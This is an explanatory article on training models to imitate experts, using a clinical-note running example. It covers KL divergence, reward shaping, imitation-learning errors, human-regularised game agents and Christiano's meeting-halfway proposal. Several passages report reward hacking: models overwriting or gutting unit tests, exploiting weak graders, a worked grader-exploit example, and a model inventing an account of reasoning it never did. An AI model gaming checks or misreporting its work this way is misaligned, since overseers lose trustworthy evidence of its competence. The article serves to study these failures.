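# Training AI toward Expert Behaviour: Regularisation, Reward Shaping and the Risk of Superficial Imitation

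## What it means to train a model toward an expert

Training a model toward an expert means adjusting it so that its outputs resemble those of a source its developers trust. The source may be an earlier version of the same model, a stronger model, or human specialists whose past work is on record. Developers train this way largely because good behaviour is often easier to show than to define. For example, a hospital that wants software to write up consultations has thousands of notes by good physicians but no formula for a good clinical note.

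A patient arrives short of breath, with sharp chest pain and a swollen calf, a week after a long flight. A specialist would write a note under the usual headings, name a possible pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and order a scan. A model trained on specialists' notes might use the same headings, abbreviations and measured tone, but put the pain down to a strained muscle and miss the diagnosis.

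### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, given the input and the text so far, and the software draws one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, so the model defines a probability distribution over outputs for any input. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. The specialists have a distribution too, since two of them would write up the same patient somewhat differently. Nobody can write down this range of likely notes, called the expert distribution, but a hospital has a collection of demonstrations, each the recorded output of one expert for one input.

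Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most direct way to train a model on examples of expert work. The training program computes the probability that the model assigns to each successive token in a specialist's note, then adjusts the model's parameters to raise those probabilities. The model doesn't generate any text during SFT, so there is no output to grade.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the notes itself. Each note receives a number called the reward, and training makes notes like the high-scoring ones more probable. The reward may come from a person, from a second model that predicts people's preferences, or from a verifier, which checks success automatically, for example by running unit tests on a program or comparing a maths answer with the known one. A verifier for the clinical note might compare its diagnosis with the one that the scan later confirmed. Lambert (2025),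 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the work after a model's initial training into SFT, tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and says SFT mainly teaches format and the basics of following instructions.

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists programming examples in which models overwrote the unit tests, deleted the assertions inside them, or ended a program early so that it passed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on medical questions with another language model as the grader. When the grader was weak, its scores rose sharply, while those of a reference panel rose much less and then levelled off. The model trained with the weak grader peaked on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, at step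 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, the benchmark score was still rising at the last checkpoint. The amount of hacking therefore depends a good deal on the quality of the check and the length of training.

### KL divergence and its two directions

To hold a policy near another distribution, or to pull it there, one needs a measure of the gap. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over outputs y,

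KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when P and Q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Because the average uses P's probabilities, swapping P and Q usually changes the answer.

Suppose that only two notes are possible for a patient, one naming a common cause and one naming a rare cause. A reference policy writes the common one 90% of the time and the rare one 10%. The policy in training writes each half the time. Then

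KL(policy ‖ reference) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

KL(reference ‖ policy) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

Researchers call KL(policy ‖ reference) reverse KL and KL(reference ‖ policy) forward KL, where the policy is the model being trained. Reverse KL averages over the policy's outputs, so it grows when the policy often produces outputs that are improbable under the reference. Forward KL averages over the reference's outputs, so it grows when the policy gives little probability to something the reference would produce.

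Forward and reverse KL differ most in extreme cases. If the policy drops the rare diagnosis and writes the common one every time, reverse KL is only 0.11 nats, lower than for the 50/50 policy, while forward KL is infinite. If instead one note in a hundred is of a kind that never occurs under the reference, reverse KL is infinite, while forward KL can rise by as little as about 0.01 nats. This matters to a developer who worries about a rare and serious diagnosis vanishing, because reverse KL penalises that loss only slightly.

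SFT minimises the forward direction. Its loss is the average of −ln policy(y) over the experts' notes, and a line of algebra, which Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, set out, gives

SFT loss = KL(expert ‖ policy) + entropy of the expert distribution.

The entropy measures how varied the experts' notes are. Training cannot change it, so lowering the loss lowers the divergence by the same amount. We can therefore run SFT on samples alone, without knowing how probable each note was for the expert who wrote it.

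Penalised reinforcement learning works in the reverse direction, and maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where β, the penalty strength, sets the price of departure. At β = 0.1 the 50/50 policy above forfeits about 0.05 units of reward. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows how programs estimate the penalty: they take text that the policy has just written, compute its log-probability under both models, and subtract. The samples come from the policy, which is what makes the divergence a reverse one. With the penalty in place, the whole objective is itself a reverse KL, toward a version of the reference reweighted in favour of high-reward outputs.

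The choice between forward and reverse KL affects how much a model learns from its teacher. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a small model to match a teacher on news facts it had not yet learned, and the model reached 38% accuracy with forward KL and 11% with reverse KL. The gap was narrower on a tool-use task, where the model went from 34% to 66% with forward KL and to 56% with reverse KL. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, suggests that this is because forward KL can introduce tokens to which the model gave almost no probability, whereas reverse-KL methods select among outputs it already produces. Selecting among existing outputs can be an advantage. In the experiments in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better for mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL kept the outputs too random for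 the task.

### What "the reference" can refer to

Papers use the word "reference" for sources that differ greatly in what a developer can get out of them.

The reference policy is often an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the same model. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the model as it was immediately after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Because the developer has this copy, a program can compute the probability it assigns to any text, including text that only the new policy would write. The checkpoint is useful as a reference because people have already seen how it behaves, even if it is not an expert at anything.

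A teacher is a stronger model whose outputs or probabilities help to train another. If the developer can run the teacher, they can inspect its probabilities just as they can a checkpoint's. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) illustrates the value of these probabilities with a car at a crossroads. A demonstration records only that the expert turned right. A teacher can also provide the probabilities, 80% for right and 20% for left, so the learner gets information about how close the decision was. A teacher that returns only finished text provides no more information than a demonstration.

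Human specialists provide only samples of their work. We don't know how likely a cardiologist would have been to write a note that the model produced, so we can't directly calculate reverse KL to the specialists. SFT on their notes is still possible, but scoring how closely the model's own notes resemble theirs requires building a scorer. This can be a text-similarity formula or a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell expert outputs from the policy's. Training will inherit any errors in the scorer. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026), a work on learning from demonstrations, also starts without a ready teacher, so the researchers have to learn one from the same demonstrations that the student is trying to imitate.

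### Penalty, reward and shaping term

Closeness to a reference can also do different jobs in an objective.

| Use | What training maximises | In the clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | success − β × departure from the reference policy | Credit for the right diagnosis, less a charge for writing unlike the model that the hospital has already approved |
| Reward | resemblance to the expert | Credit for reading like a specialist's note, and for nothing else |
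| Shaping term | success + weight × resemblance to the expert | Credit for the right diagnosis, plus a smaller amount for likeness, to help the model get there sooner |

A penalty for moving away from a reference model and a reward for resembling an expert can be the same mathematical expression, but they affect training differently because the policy starts in a different place. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, the penalty is zero at first and grows with any movement, which restrains the policy while some other reward changes it. A resemblance reward starts low and rises as the policy moves toward the expert, so it drives the change itself. Thinking Machines turned the penalty into a resemblance reward with a one-line change to existing code, replacing the earlier checkpoint with a teacher. LMSYS (2026) describes a similar switch in the training software Miles. If the task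 reward is zero, the teacher's signal drives all the learning; otherwise, the signal is added to the task reward. A description of a training run that mentions only "a KL term" omits which model the policy is compared with and whether anything else earns reward.

Reward shaping adds terms to the reward to guide learning toward behaviour that scores well on the original reward. A verifier returns one number for a whole note, and a weak model may fail nearly every time, which leaves it little to learn from. A shaping term for likeness to an expert helps because likeness varies by degrees, so even two failed notes differ in score. But if the term's weight is too large, likeness becomes worth pursuing for its own sake. If the policy can collect most of the available reward by improving its prose, the term is in practice a resemblance reward.

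### On-policy training and compounding errors

Training is on-policy when the model learns from its own outputs, and off-policy when it learns from someone else's. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, while SFT on expert notes is usually off-policy. Thinking Machines compare off-policy training to watching a grandmaster play chess, where the moves are excellent but occur in positions a novice rarely reaches. Reinforcement learning is like playing one's own games and hearing only who won. The player learns from positions they actually reach, but can't tell from the result which move lost the game.

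When a model learns only by imitating expert examples, its errors can build on one another. During SFT, it makes every prediction from text that a specialist wrote, but in use it continues from text it wrote itself. Suppose it writes in the patient's history that the pain began after lifting boxes, a detail no specialist would have made up. The rest of the note then continues from a history unlike anything in the training data, and "strained muscle" becomes the natural conclusion.

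The classic bound on an imitating policy's mistakes appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a policy differs from the expert with probability ε per step in situations the expert would encounter, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average when it acts alone for T steps. One factor of T counts the steps at which the policy might first leave those situations, and the other counts the steps it may then get wrong. For a text of 100 tokens and an ε of 0.001, the average would be 0.1 mistakes per text if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, and 10 in the worst case.

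Their remedy, DAgger, has the expert comment on the learner's own situations:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run it, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again, and repeat.

If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, mistakes now grow in proportion to T instead of T². Ross and colleagues tested the method on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., and it beat earlier approaches on both. Using it for clinical notes would mean repeatedly paying specialists to correct the model's half-written drafts. A teacher model can do that job far more cheaply, which explains much of the interest in on-policy methods for language models. However, Song and Zheng (2026) caution in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that even a capable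 teacher can mislead when it has to continue from a student's mistake.

Researchers disagree about how well the quadratic bound describes real language models. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same worst case for a student model that learns from a teacher's texts. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that copying with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, need not get worse with length. Their proof requires that the total reward has a fixed range and that the model can represent the expert exactly. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks brought no extra loss.

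The second condition matters most. When Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped it in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, they found that errors grow with length and that no objective that sums losses token by token can fully avoid this. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the problem can be even worse for robots, with errors growing exponentially when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. However, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that well-tuned off-policy training recovered the skills of several teachers about as well as on-policy training did.

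T²ε is therefore an upper bound and a poor prediction. The clinical model still gives some cause for concern, because the specialist examined the patient and the model has only a transcript. Part of what determined the specialist's note is missing from the input, and training the model to copy more notes will not supply it.

On-policy training also tends to keep a model close to where it started, with or without a penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that among the many policies that solve a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning favours those near the original model in KL divergence, while SFT can move arbitrarily far away. Chen and colleagues found that on-policy reinforcement learning also erases fewer of the model's older skills than SFT, and traced the benefit to the on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty changed little in most of their runs. When a trained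 model has stayed near its reference, the penalty may therefore be only part of the reason.

### Measuring resemblance and measuring competence

A program can compare a model's note with a specialist's in a fraction of a second, without anyone needing to know what was wrong with the patient. Some formulas count shared words and phrases, while others, such as BERTScore, compare numerical representations of meaning.

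The scores can depend very little on whether an answer is correct. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the medical AI company Harrison.ai, includes pairs of radiology reports on the same images, one clinically right and one clinically wrong, whose BERTScores differ by only 0.01 to 0.09. A reply stating that the image did not allow a conclusion scored about 0.81, comparable to fully correct reports. "Cervical spondylosis", a terse and correct answer, scored zero on word overlap. The company was arguing for its own metric and had reason to pick striking cases, but they are easy to check by eye.

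Training a model toward expert notes can raise its similarity scores, but those scores don't establish whether its notes are good. In *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025), researchers tuned a model on nursing notes for heart-failure patients, and its BERTScore against expert notes rose from about 0.83 to 0.89. The paper's list of errors includes a note that recorded "Glucose elevated" but omitted the reading, 307 mg/dL, and the insulin given for it. The evaluation of *ASCRIBE* (2026), a system for writing clinical notes in Thai, uses one set of measures for similarity to physicians' notes and another for how many of the clinically important facts each note contains. Somebody had to decide beforehand which facts were important, and that step takes the most work. Assessing competence usually requires an outcome, such as a scan result, or a second specialist's time.

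A shortcut is a surface property, such as length or a familiar set of headings, that earns reward for resembling expert work without the skill behind it. Shortcuts matter more as training gets stronger. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites experiments in which harder optimisation and more capable models widened the gap between the reward designers measured and the one they intended. In medicine, a note that mistakes a clot for a strained muscle may share its headings, abbreviations and most of its sentences with the correct note. A similarity score can then reflect the error only through the few words that differ, although the patient's treatment depends on them.

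## Choosing the expert and what to copy from it

A model trained on a specialist's notes could copy the diagnoses, the tests ordered, the headings, the tone, and the doctor's habit of leaving out the patient's weight. Before choosing a training method, a developer has to decide which of these features matter and whose notes to collect. Both decisions depend on why the developer wants the model to resemble the expert.

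### Four aims and the reference each calls for

To keep a model's general abilities intact while it learns something new, the reference should be an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The checkpoint only needs to have the abilities worth keeping, even if it is poor at the new task. But a strong penalty for departing from a checkpoint that lacks the new skill makes that skill harder to learn. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) rewarded a model for success and penalised its KL divergence from its own earlier checkpoint. With a penalty strength of 0.001, the model did as well as one trained without a penalty, but with 0.1 it scored more than five percentage points lower.

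Passing on a skill requires an expert that has it, either a teacher model or human specialists. The developer also has to decide how closely to copy the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that some tasks require the expert's precise path, while others allow a different route to the same result. A copy isn't normally meant to outperform its expert, but it can still be useful. For example, a neural network that imitates a slow planning program may run much faster and handle larger problems.

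Sometimes people value an expert's manner itself. A hospital might want its letters to patients to read like those of a doctor whose patients always understand what they have to do next, even if that doctor isn't its best diagnostician. A similarity score is a reasonable measure of success for this aim, though not for medical skill.

The last aim is to fit in with people who follow conventions. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone nearby does the same. A driver can't work out which side to choose from skill alone, so the model has to copy the people it will meet, including the mediocre ones.

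### Human-regularised play in Diplomacy

Board games let researchers study conventions and measure the results with a clear score. Many game-playing programs learn by playing copies of themselves, which is called self-play. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, self-play can in principle find a strategy that at least breaks even on average against any opponent. But in games that involve cooperation, the copies may settle on signals and expectations that work among themselves but that no human shares.

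In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied Diplomacy, a game in which this happens. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They move at the same time and can hardly win without support from others. The "no-press" version forbids talking, so players can signal their intentions only through moves. An earlier self-play program, DORA, was superhuman in a two-player variant but did poorly in the full game when the other players weren't copies of itself.

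Their remedy gives each player the objective

expected score − λ × KL(policy ‖ imitation policy),

where λ plays the part of the penalty strength β. The imitation policy is a model trained to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It supplies the move probabilities that the human games alone do not. The policy that maximises this objective, for given play by the others, chooses each move with a probability proportional to

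(probability under the imitation policy) × exp(value of the move / λ).

Suppose people play move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, and B is worth 0.1 more in expected score. The policy then plays B 23% of the time with λ = 0.1 and more than 99.9% of the time with λ = 0.01.

The researchers used this rule inside self-play:

1. Fit the imitation policy to human games and freeze it.
2. Play games of self-play. On each turn, search for good moves for all seven players, drawing each player's λ at random from a set. A high λ represents someone who sticks to human habits, and a low λ someone who plays mainly to win.
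3. Train the program's networks, which propose moves and estimate the value of positions, on the results.
4. In a real game, run the same search, but let the program choose its own move with a very low λ.

After the opening turn, the program's own λ was 0.0001, so the penalty hardly constrained its choice among the moves it considered. The human data mattered more for modelling the other six players. The program fitted in largely because it predicted that they would behave like people.

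The team, which called its agents Diplodocus, then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. An equal share of the score for each of the seven players would be about 14%.

| Agent | Training | Average score (± standard error) | Elo rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
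| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to players who act exactly like the imitation policy | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

Each agent played 50 games, so the margins of error are wide, and Bakhtin and colleagues say that the tournament doesn't prove Diplodocus better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much larger. Starting from human play wasn't enough on its own. Another agent began self-play as a copy of the imitation policy, with no penalty for departing from it, and drifted away from human moves as training continued. It ended far behind Diplodocus-High both in score against human-like opponents and in predicting human moves.

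### Which people, and how much data

Work on the card game Hanabi shows that how well a program cooperates with people depends on whose conventions it has learned. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give a limited number of hints to help the team score up to 25 points. Programs trained by self-play can average over 24 with copies of themselves. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, trained a human-regularised agent on about 240,000 games from one website and paired it with 56 volunteers. The volunteers averaged 17.2 points with the agent and 14.5 with human experts they had never met. But the 14 volunteers who were experts scored 23.1 with fellow experts and 19.3 with the agent. The researchers suggest that experts share well-known conventions, and that few of them play on the website that supplied the data.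 If so, an agent meant to play with experts needs to be trained on expert games.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected over 100,000 two-player games from a site whose players follow a published set of conventions. They used human-regularised training to build stand-ins for those players, so that other researchers can test their agents without recruiting people.

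Much less data can be enough if the program gets its skill from another source. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, fitted an imitation policy to 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play in a simulator, with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and a forward-KL penalty for differing from the imitation policy. In simulated traffic made of recorded human drivers, the new policy was at fault in a collision in 0.7% of runs, compared with 2.1% for self-play without human data. However, it left the road more often, in 1.4% of runs instead of 0.6%.

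The same experiments show that the system that drives most like a human isn't necessarily the safest. A system trained mainly by imitation, on 52 days of recordings, scored highest for realism but caused collisions in 1.6% of runs. The self-play policy was less realistic but safer, presumably because it had practised for the equivalent of about 60 years with a reward for reaching its destination without crashing. The recorded drivers can't react to the car, so nobody knows how well these results carry over to real roads.

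Penalising a model for diverging from its future partner doesn't always help the two work together. In the tandem experiments, the earlier checkpoint used for the KL penalty was also the weaker model that shared work with the trained one. The penalty did not improve their accuracy when one handed over to the other, and at the higher strength accuracy was the lowest of all the methods compared. The penalty compared the two models' next-token probabilities on text that the stronger model wrote alone. The reward also came from answers it wrote alone, so nothing in the training depended on whether the weaker model could continue from what it received.

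### Defects in demonstrations

Even after choosing the right people, a developer may have poor records of their work, most obviously because experts make mistakes. Hu and colleagues report that imitation policies often do worse than the average of the players they copy. In their own Hanabi data, though, human games averaged 15.9 points and the imitation policy scored 19.7 when paired with itself. One reason is that it always played its most probable move, which removes occasional slips. This doesn't remove mistakes that most people make. If nine in ten physicians forget to examine the legs, the most probable note will omit the examination. Some methods that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis survey therefore reduce the expert's influence where the data seem unreliable. Demonstrations may also contain cheating, which is harder to spot because the result looks good.

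Two experts can also disagree without either being wrong. One physician orders a blood test before a scan, and another goes straight to the scan. A model trained with SFT on both will do each some of the time, which reflects the profession accurately but may confuse a ward that wants one procedure. The danger is greater when the output is a number and the model averages the demonstrations. If half the drivers steer 20 degrees left around an obstacle and half steer 20 degrees right, the angle that minimises the average squared error is zero, which steers the car into the obstacle. Labelling each demonstration by author, school or skill level lets the model learn the alternatives separately. Hu and colleagues did something similar when they told their model of human players how strong a player to imitate.

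Many records contain only the final answer. *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* (Yuan, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, argues that the same action can come from different reasoning, and that experts in the same situation can weigh it differently. The note "CT scan ordered" doesn't show whether the physician suspected a clot or was following a rule for everyone with chest pain. The difference matters for a patient to whom the rule doesn't apply. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward an expert was pursuing from the expert's behaviour, so that a model can pursue it in new circumstances. But several rewards may explain the same notes equally well. Asking physicians to write down what they considered and ruled out gives the model more information about their reasoning, although their accounts can be incomplete.

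The expert may also have information that the model doesn't have. Suppose that 100 consultation transcripts read alike, but 20 of the patients had a swollen calf that the physician noticed and nobody mentioned aloud. The physicians ordered scans for those 20. The best possible imitation from transcripts alone orders scans at random for 20% of patients. This matches the physicians' scan rate, but on average it scans only 4 of the 20 patients who need it, and 16 who don't. The model will also write "left calf swollen" in about 20 notes, because the physicians did, and about 16 of those patients will have normal legs.

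Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers this objection in the Arbital essay *Against mimicry* and judges it not too serious, since a model can still use the information it has to predict what the human would do. He is right about prediction, but a model that predicts a specialist's behaviour well can still treat a patient badly. Someone has to add the missing finding to the model's input or change what the specialist writes.

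### Causal confusion

A model can see everything the expert saw and still learn to rely on the wrong part. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from a camera showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because braking lasts for a while, the light is a very good predictor that the driver is still braking, and the model learns to brake when the light is on. When the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so seeing a pedestrian in the road doesn't make it brake. A second model, trained with the dashboard hidden, has to rely on the road and drives well.

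This is called causal confusion, where the copier relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. It is hard to detect from demonstrations because the light and the brake go together in all of them, including those held back for testing. The researchers reproduced the effect in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous move as a number in a corner of the screen. The model trained with this number predicted held-out expert moves better than the model trained without it, but scored worse when it played.

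De Haan and colleagues also cite other researchers' experiment in a realistic driving game. A model that saw the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that did not, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The same problem could arise in a clinic. A model might be trained on transcripts in which the physician often says, "I'd like to get a scan of your chest," and learn to write "possible pulmonary embolism" after that sentence. If the hospital then uses the model to advise physicians before they decide whether to order a scan, the sentence won't be there and the model won't suggest the diagnosis.

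De Haan and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. They first train one policy that can act on any subset of the inputs, where each subset is a guess about what the expert was responding to. Then they either let the policy act with different subsets and keep the one that earns the most reward, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. On two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to find the true causes of the expert's actions. The method needs inputs that separate into meaningful factors, which a camera image doesn't provide by itself. Asking the expert didn't work on the video games.

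Researchers have since found the problem in many forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that repeat the expert's previous action. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that finds a cup by looking at the bowl that always stood next to it. *GABRIL* (2025) steers the model's attention toward what mattered by using recordings of where the human looked. The problem also occurs when models learn from people's judgements instead of demonstrations. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes robot experiments in which reward models trained on people's preferences picked up the wrong causes, even with many comparisons.

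*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls these failures a standing hazard. Some researchers attribute them to the difference between the situations the expert encounters and those the learner encounters, rather than to a separate causal problem. Whichever explanation is right, each case has so far needed its own fix or DAgger, which is general but requires a lot of extra labelling from the expert. In the robot system the paper studies, copying part of the input reproduces the demonstrations perfectly, so collecting more of them cannot teach the model to do anything else.

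### Christiano's proposal to meet halfway

The defects above concern what the model learns from the expert's behaviour, but imitation can also fail when the model is physically or computationally unable to do what the expert does. In *Against mimicry*, a human stacks blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time; otherwise the pile falls. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the same blocks. It can, however, knock them over just as the human does. Christiano points out that, on many definitions of "best", the robot's best imitation of the human is to fail every time.

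The KL divergence from the first section confirms this. If the robot always fails, reverse KL to the human is ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, reverse KL is infinite, because the human never does that. Forward KL is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot can never succeed quickly, so it doesn't favour slow success over failure.

Christiano's answer, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is to have the human change. The proposal has three actors: Hugh, a human; Arthur, the AI system in training; and Eva, a second AI system that acts as a discriminator. They play a repeated game:

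1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at both results and guesses which is Hugh's.
3. Hugh adjusts his method to look as much like Arthur as possible, but must always complete the task.
4. Arthur adjusts to look like Hugh. He gets no reward for the task itself.
5. The game continues until Eva can't tell them apart, or until Hugh or Arthur can't get any closer.

In the block example, Eva soon learns that anything quick is Hugh's work. Hugh then slows down to 10 seconds. Hugh and Arthur now both stack blocks slowly and successfully, and Arthur can learn to do it.

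Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a similar example from a video game. The human collects stars, which the AI can't learn to do, so Eva uses star collecting to identify the human. An AI trained to satisfy that rule may chase stars and end with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. Under the proposal, the human sees the rule, stops collecting stars, and earns points in other ways, so Eva has to find a new rule. Eva also has to train against all of Arthur's earlier strategies, because training only against his latest one could leave the two cycling through the same strategies.

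The argument that Arthur ends up competent assumes that Hugh always succeeds and that Eva can distinguish success from failure. If Arthur were failing, Eva could tell Arthur from Hugh, so once Eva can't, Arthur must be succeeding. But the second assumption is false if Eva judges clinical notes by their headings and tone. Eva will then accept a note with the wrong diagnosis, and the conclusion no longer follows.

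Even with a perfect Eva, the method reaches only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. A task is in the intersection if both can do it in ways Eva can't tell apart. This can be less than either can do alone. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but the intersection includes no way of moving because Eva can tell walking from crawling.

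Suppose a model can find a clot on a CT scan only by comparing faint differences in brightness across hundreds of images, while a radiologist finds the same clots by following the blood vessels. The result of training the model to imitate the radiologist depends on how much of their work the evaluator sees. If the evaluator sees only the location of the clot, the answers match and the model can learn the task in its own way. If the evaluator sees every step, training gets stuck even though both can do the task, because the model can't follow the vessels and the radiologist can't do the comparisons. If the evaluator sees a written explanation, the model may pass by giving the right location and inventing an account of vessels it never followed.

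Christiano suggests giving Hugh AI assistants for such cases. Software could make the brightness comparisons for the radiologist, who would then submit them as a demonstration. This enlarges the intersection, but the radiologist now has to vouch for steps that no human could check by eye. A simpler solution is to reward the model for locations that later tests confirm, and let it work however it can. But this loses the property Christiano hoped for, that Arthur only tries to pass for a human and never searches for ways to bring about an outcome. Some people consider that property a source of safety.

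The full game would also take a lot of human effort, since someone has to study Eva's judgements and keep adjusting their own way of working. Christiano proposes playing it only now and then once Arthur is in use. Most of Arthur's decisions would take effect at once, but occasionally the system would pause, Hugh would produce an answer without seeing Arthur's, and Eva would try to tell which was which. The essays include no experiments, and Christiano notes that similar systems work only if the discriminator and the model it judges stay roughly equal in strength.

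Developers can use the basic idea without building Eva. In the swollen calf example, the hospital could ask specialists to write their notes from the transcript alone. They would then write "legs not described, examine for swelling" instead of recording a finding that isn't in the transcript. These demonstrations would be less complete than the specialists' usual notes, but the model could learn to produce them without inventing findings.

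## Penalising departure from a reference model

The rule the Diplomacy agents used to choose their moves applies to any model trained with a KL penalty, including a language model. A developer can use it to estimate, before training starts, what a given penalty would allow.

### The objective and its solution

For a single input, the objective from the first section, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, is a sum over all possible outputs y:

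Σ policy(y) × [ reward(y) − β × ln( policy(y) / ref(y) ) ].

The reward can go inside the logarithm, because reward(y) equals β × ln exp(reward(y)/β). The sum then becomes

−β × Σ policy(y) × ln( policy(y) / [ ref(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) ] ).

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the weights in square brackets don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

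best(y) = ref(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z.

In terms of this distribution, the objective equals

β × ln Z − β × KL(policy ‖ best).

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The objective is therefore highest when the policy equals best(y). Lambert calls this distribution the "reward-tilted reference" in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*.

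Under this formula, if the reference gives an output a probability of exactly zero, the best policy does too, whatever the reward. Only the reward divided by β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.05 can therefore be a much stronger penalty in one project than in another.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference model writes three kinds of note for the patient with chest pain. Ninety per cent are ordinary notes, which get a reward of 0. Nine per cent are better notes that name the embolism, which get a reward of 1. One per cent list every known cause of chest pain, and a flawed grader gives this exploit a reward of 3. At β = 1 the three weights are 0.90, 0.09 × e = 0.245 and 0.01 × e³ = 0.201. They total 1.346, so the exploit's share is 0.201/1.346, or 15%.

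| β | Ordinary note | Better note | Exploit | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0 nats |
| 2 | 82% | 14% | 4% | 0.04 nats |
| 1 | 67% | 18% | 15% | 0.33 nats |
| 0.5 | 16% | 12% | 72% | 2.84 nats |
| 0.25 | 0.06% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 4.57 nats |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises the exploit's share almost fivefold. The exploit becomes more common than the ordinary note once β falls below 3/ln 90, or about 0.67.

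No value of β makes the model usually write the better note. That note's share of outputs peaks at about 19%, near β = 0.8, where the exploit's share is already 26%. A stronger penalty limits the exploit but also prevents most of the improvement, because the exploit and the better note are both rare under the reference model. If the developer instead fixed the grader so that the exploit scored 0, the better note's share would be 84% at β = 0.25.

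A policy that always writes the exploit has a KL divergence from the reference of 1 × ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats. In general, a policy that always chooses an output with probability p under the reference has a KL divergence of −ln p. At β = 0.25, the penalty for 4.6 nats is 1.15 units of reward, while switching to the exploit raises the average reward from 0.12 to 3.

The penalty depends only on how unusual the output is under the reference model, not on how much harm it does, and it grows slowly as outputs become rarer. An exploit that the reference would write once in a million attempts incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats. Over a 500-token note, that is less than 0.03 nats per token, so a developer who watches only the per-token average could easily miss it. The weakness of the penalty matters more as the policy gets better at finding such outputs.

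### Why the outputs become alike

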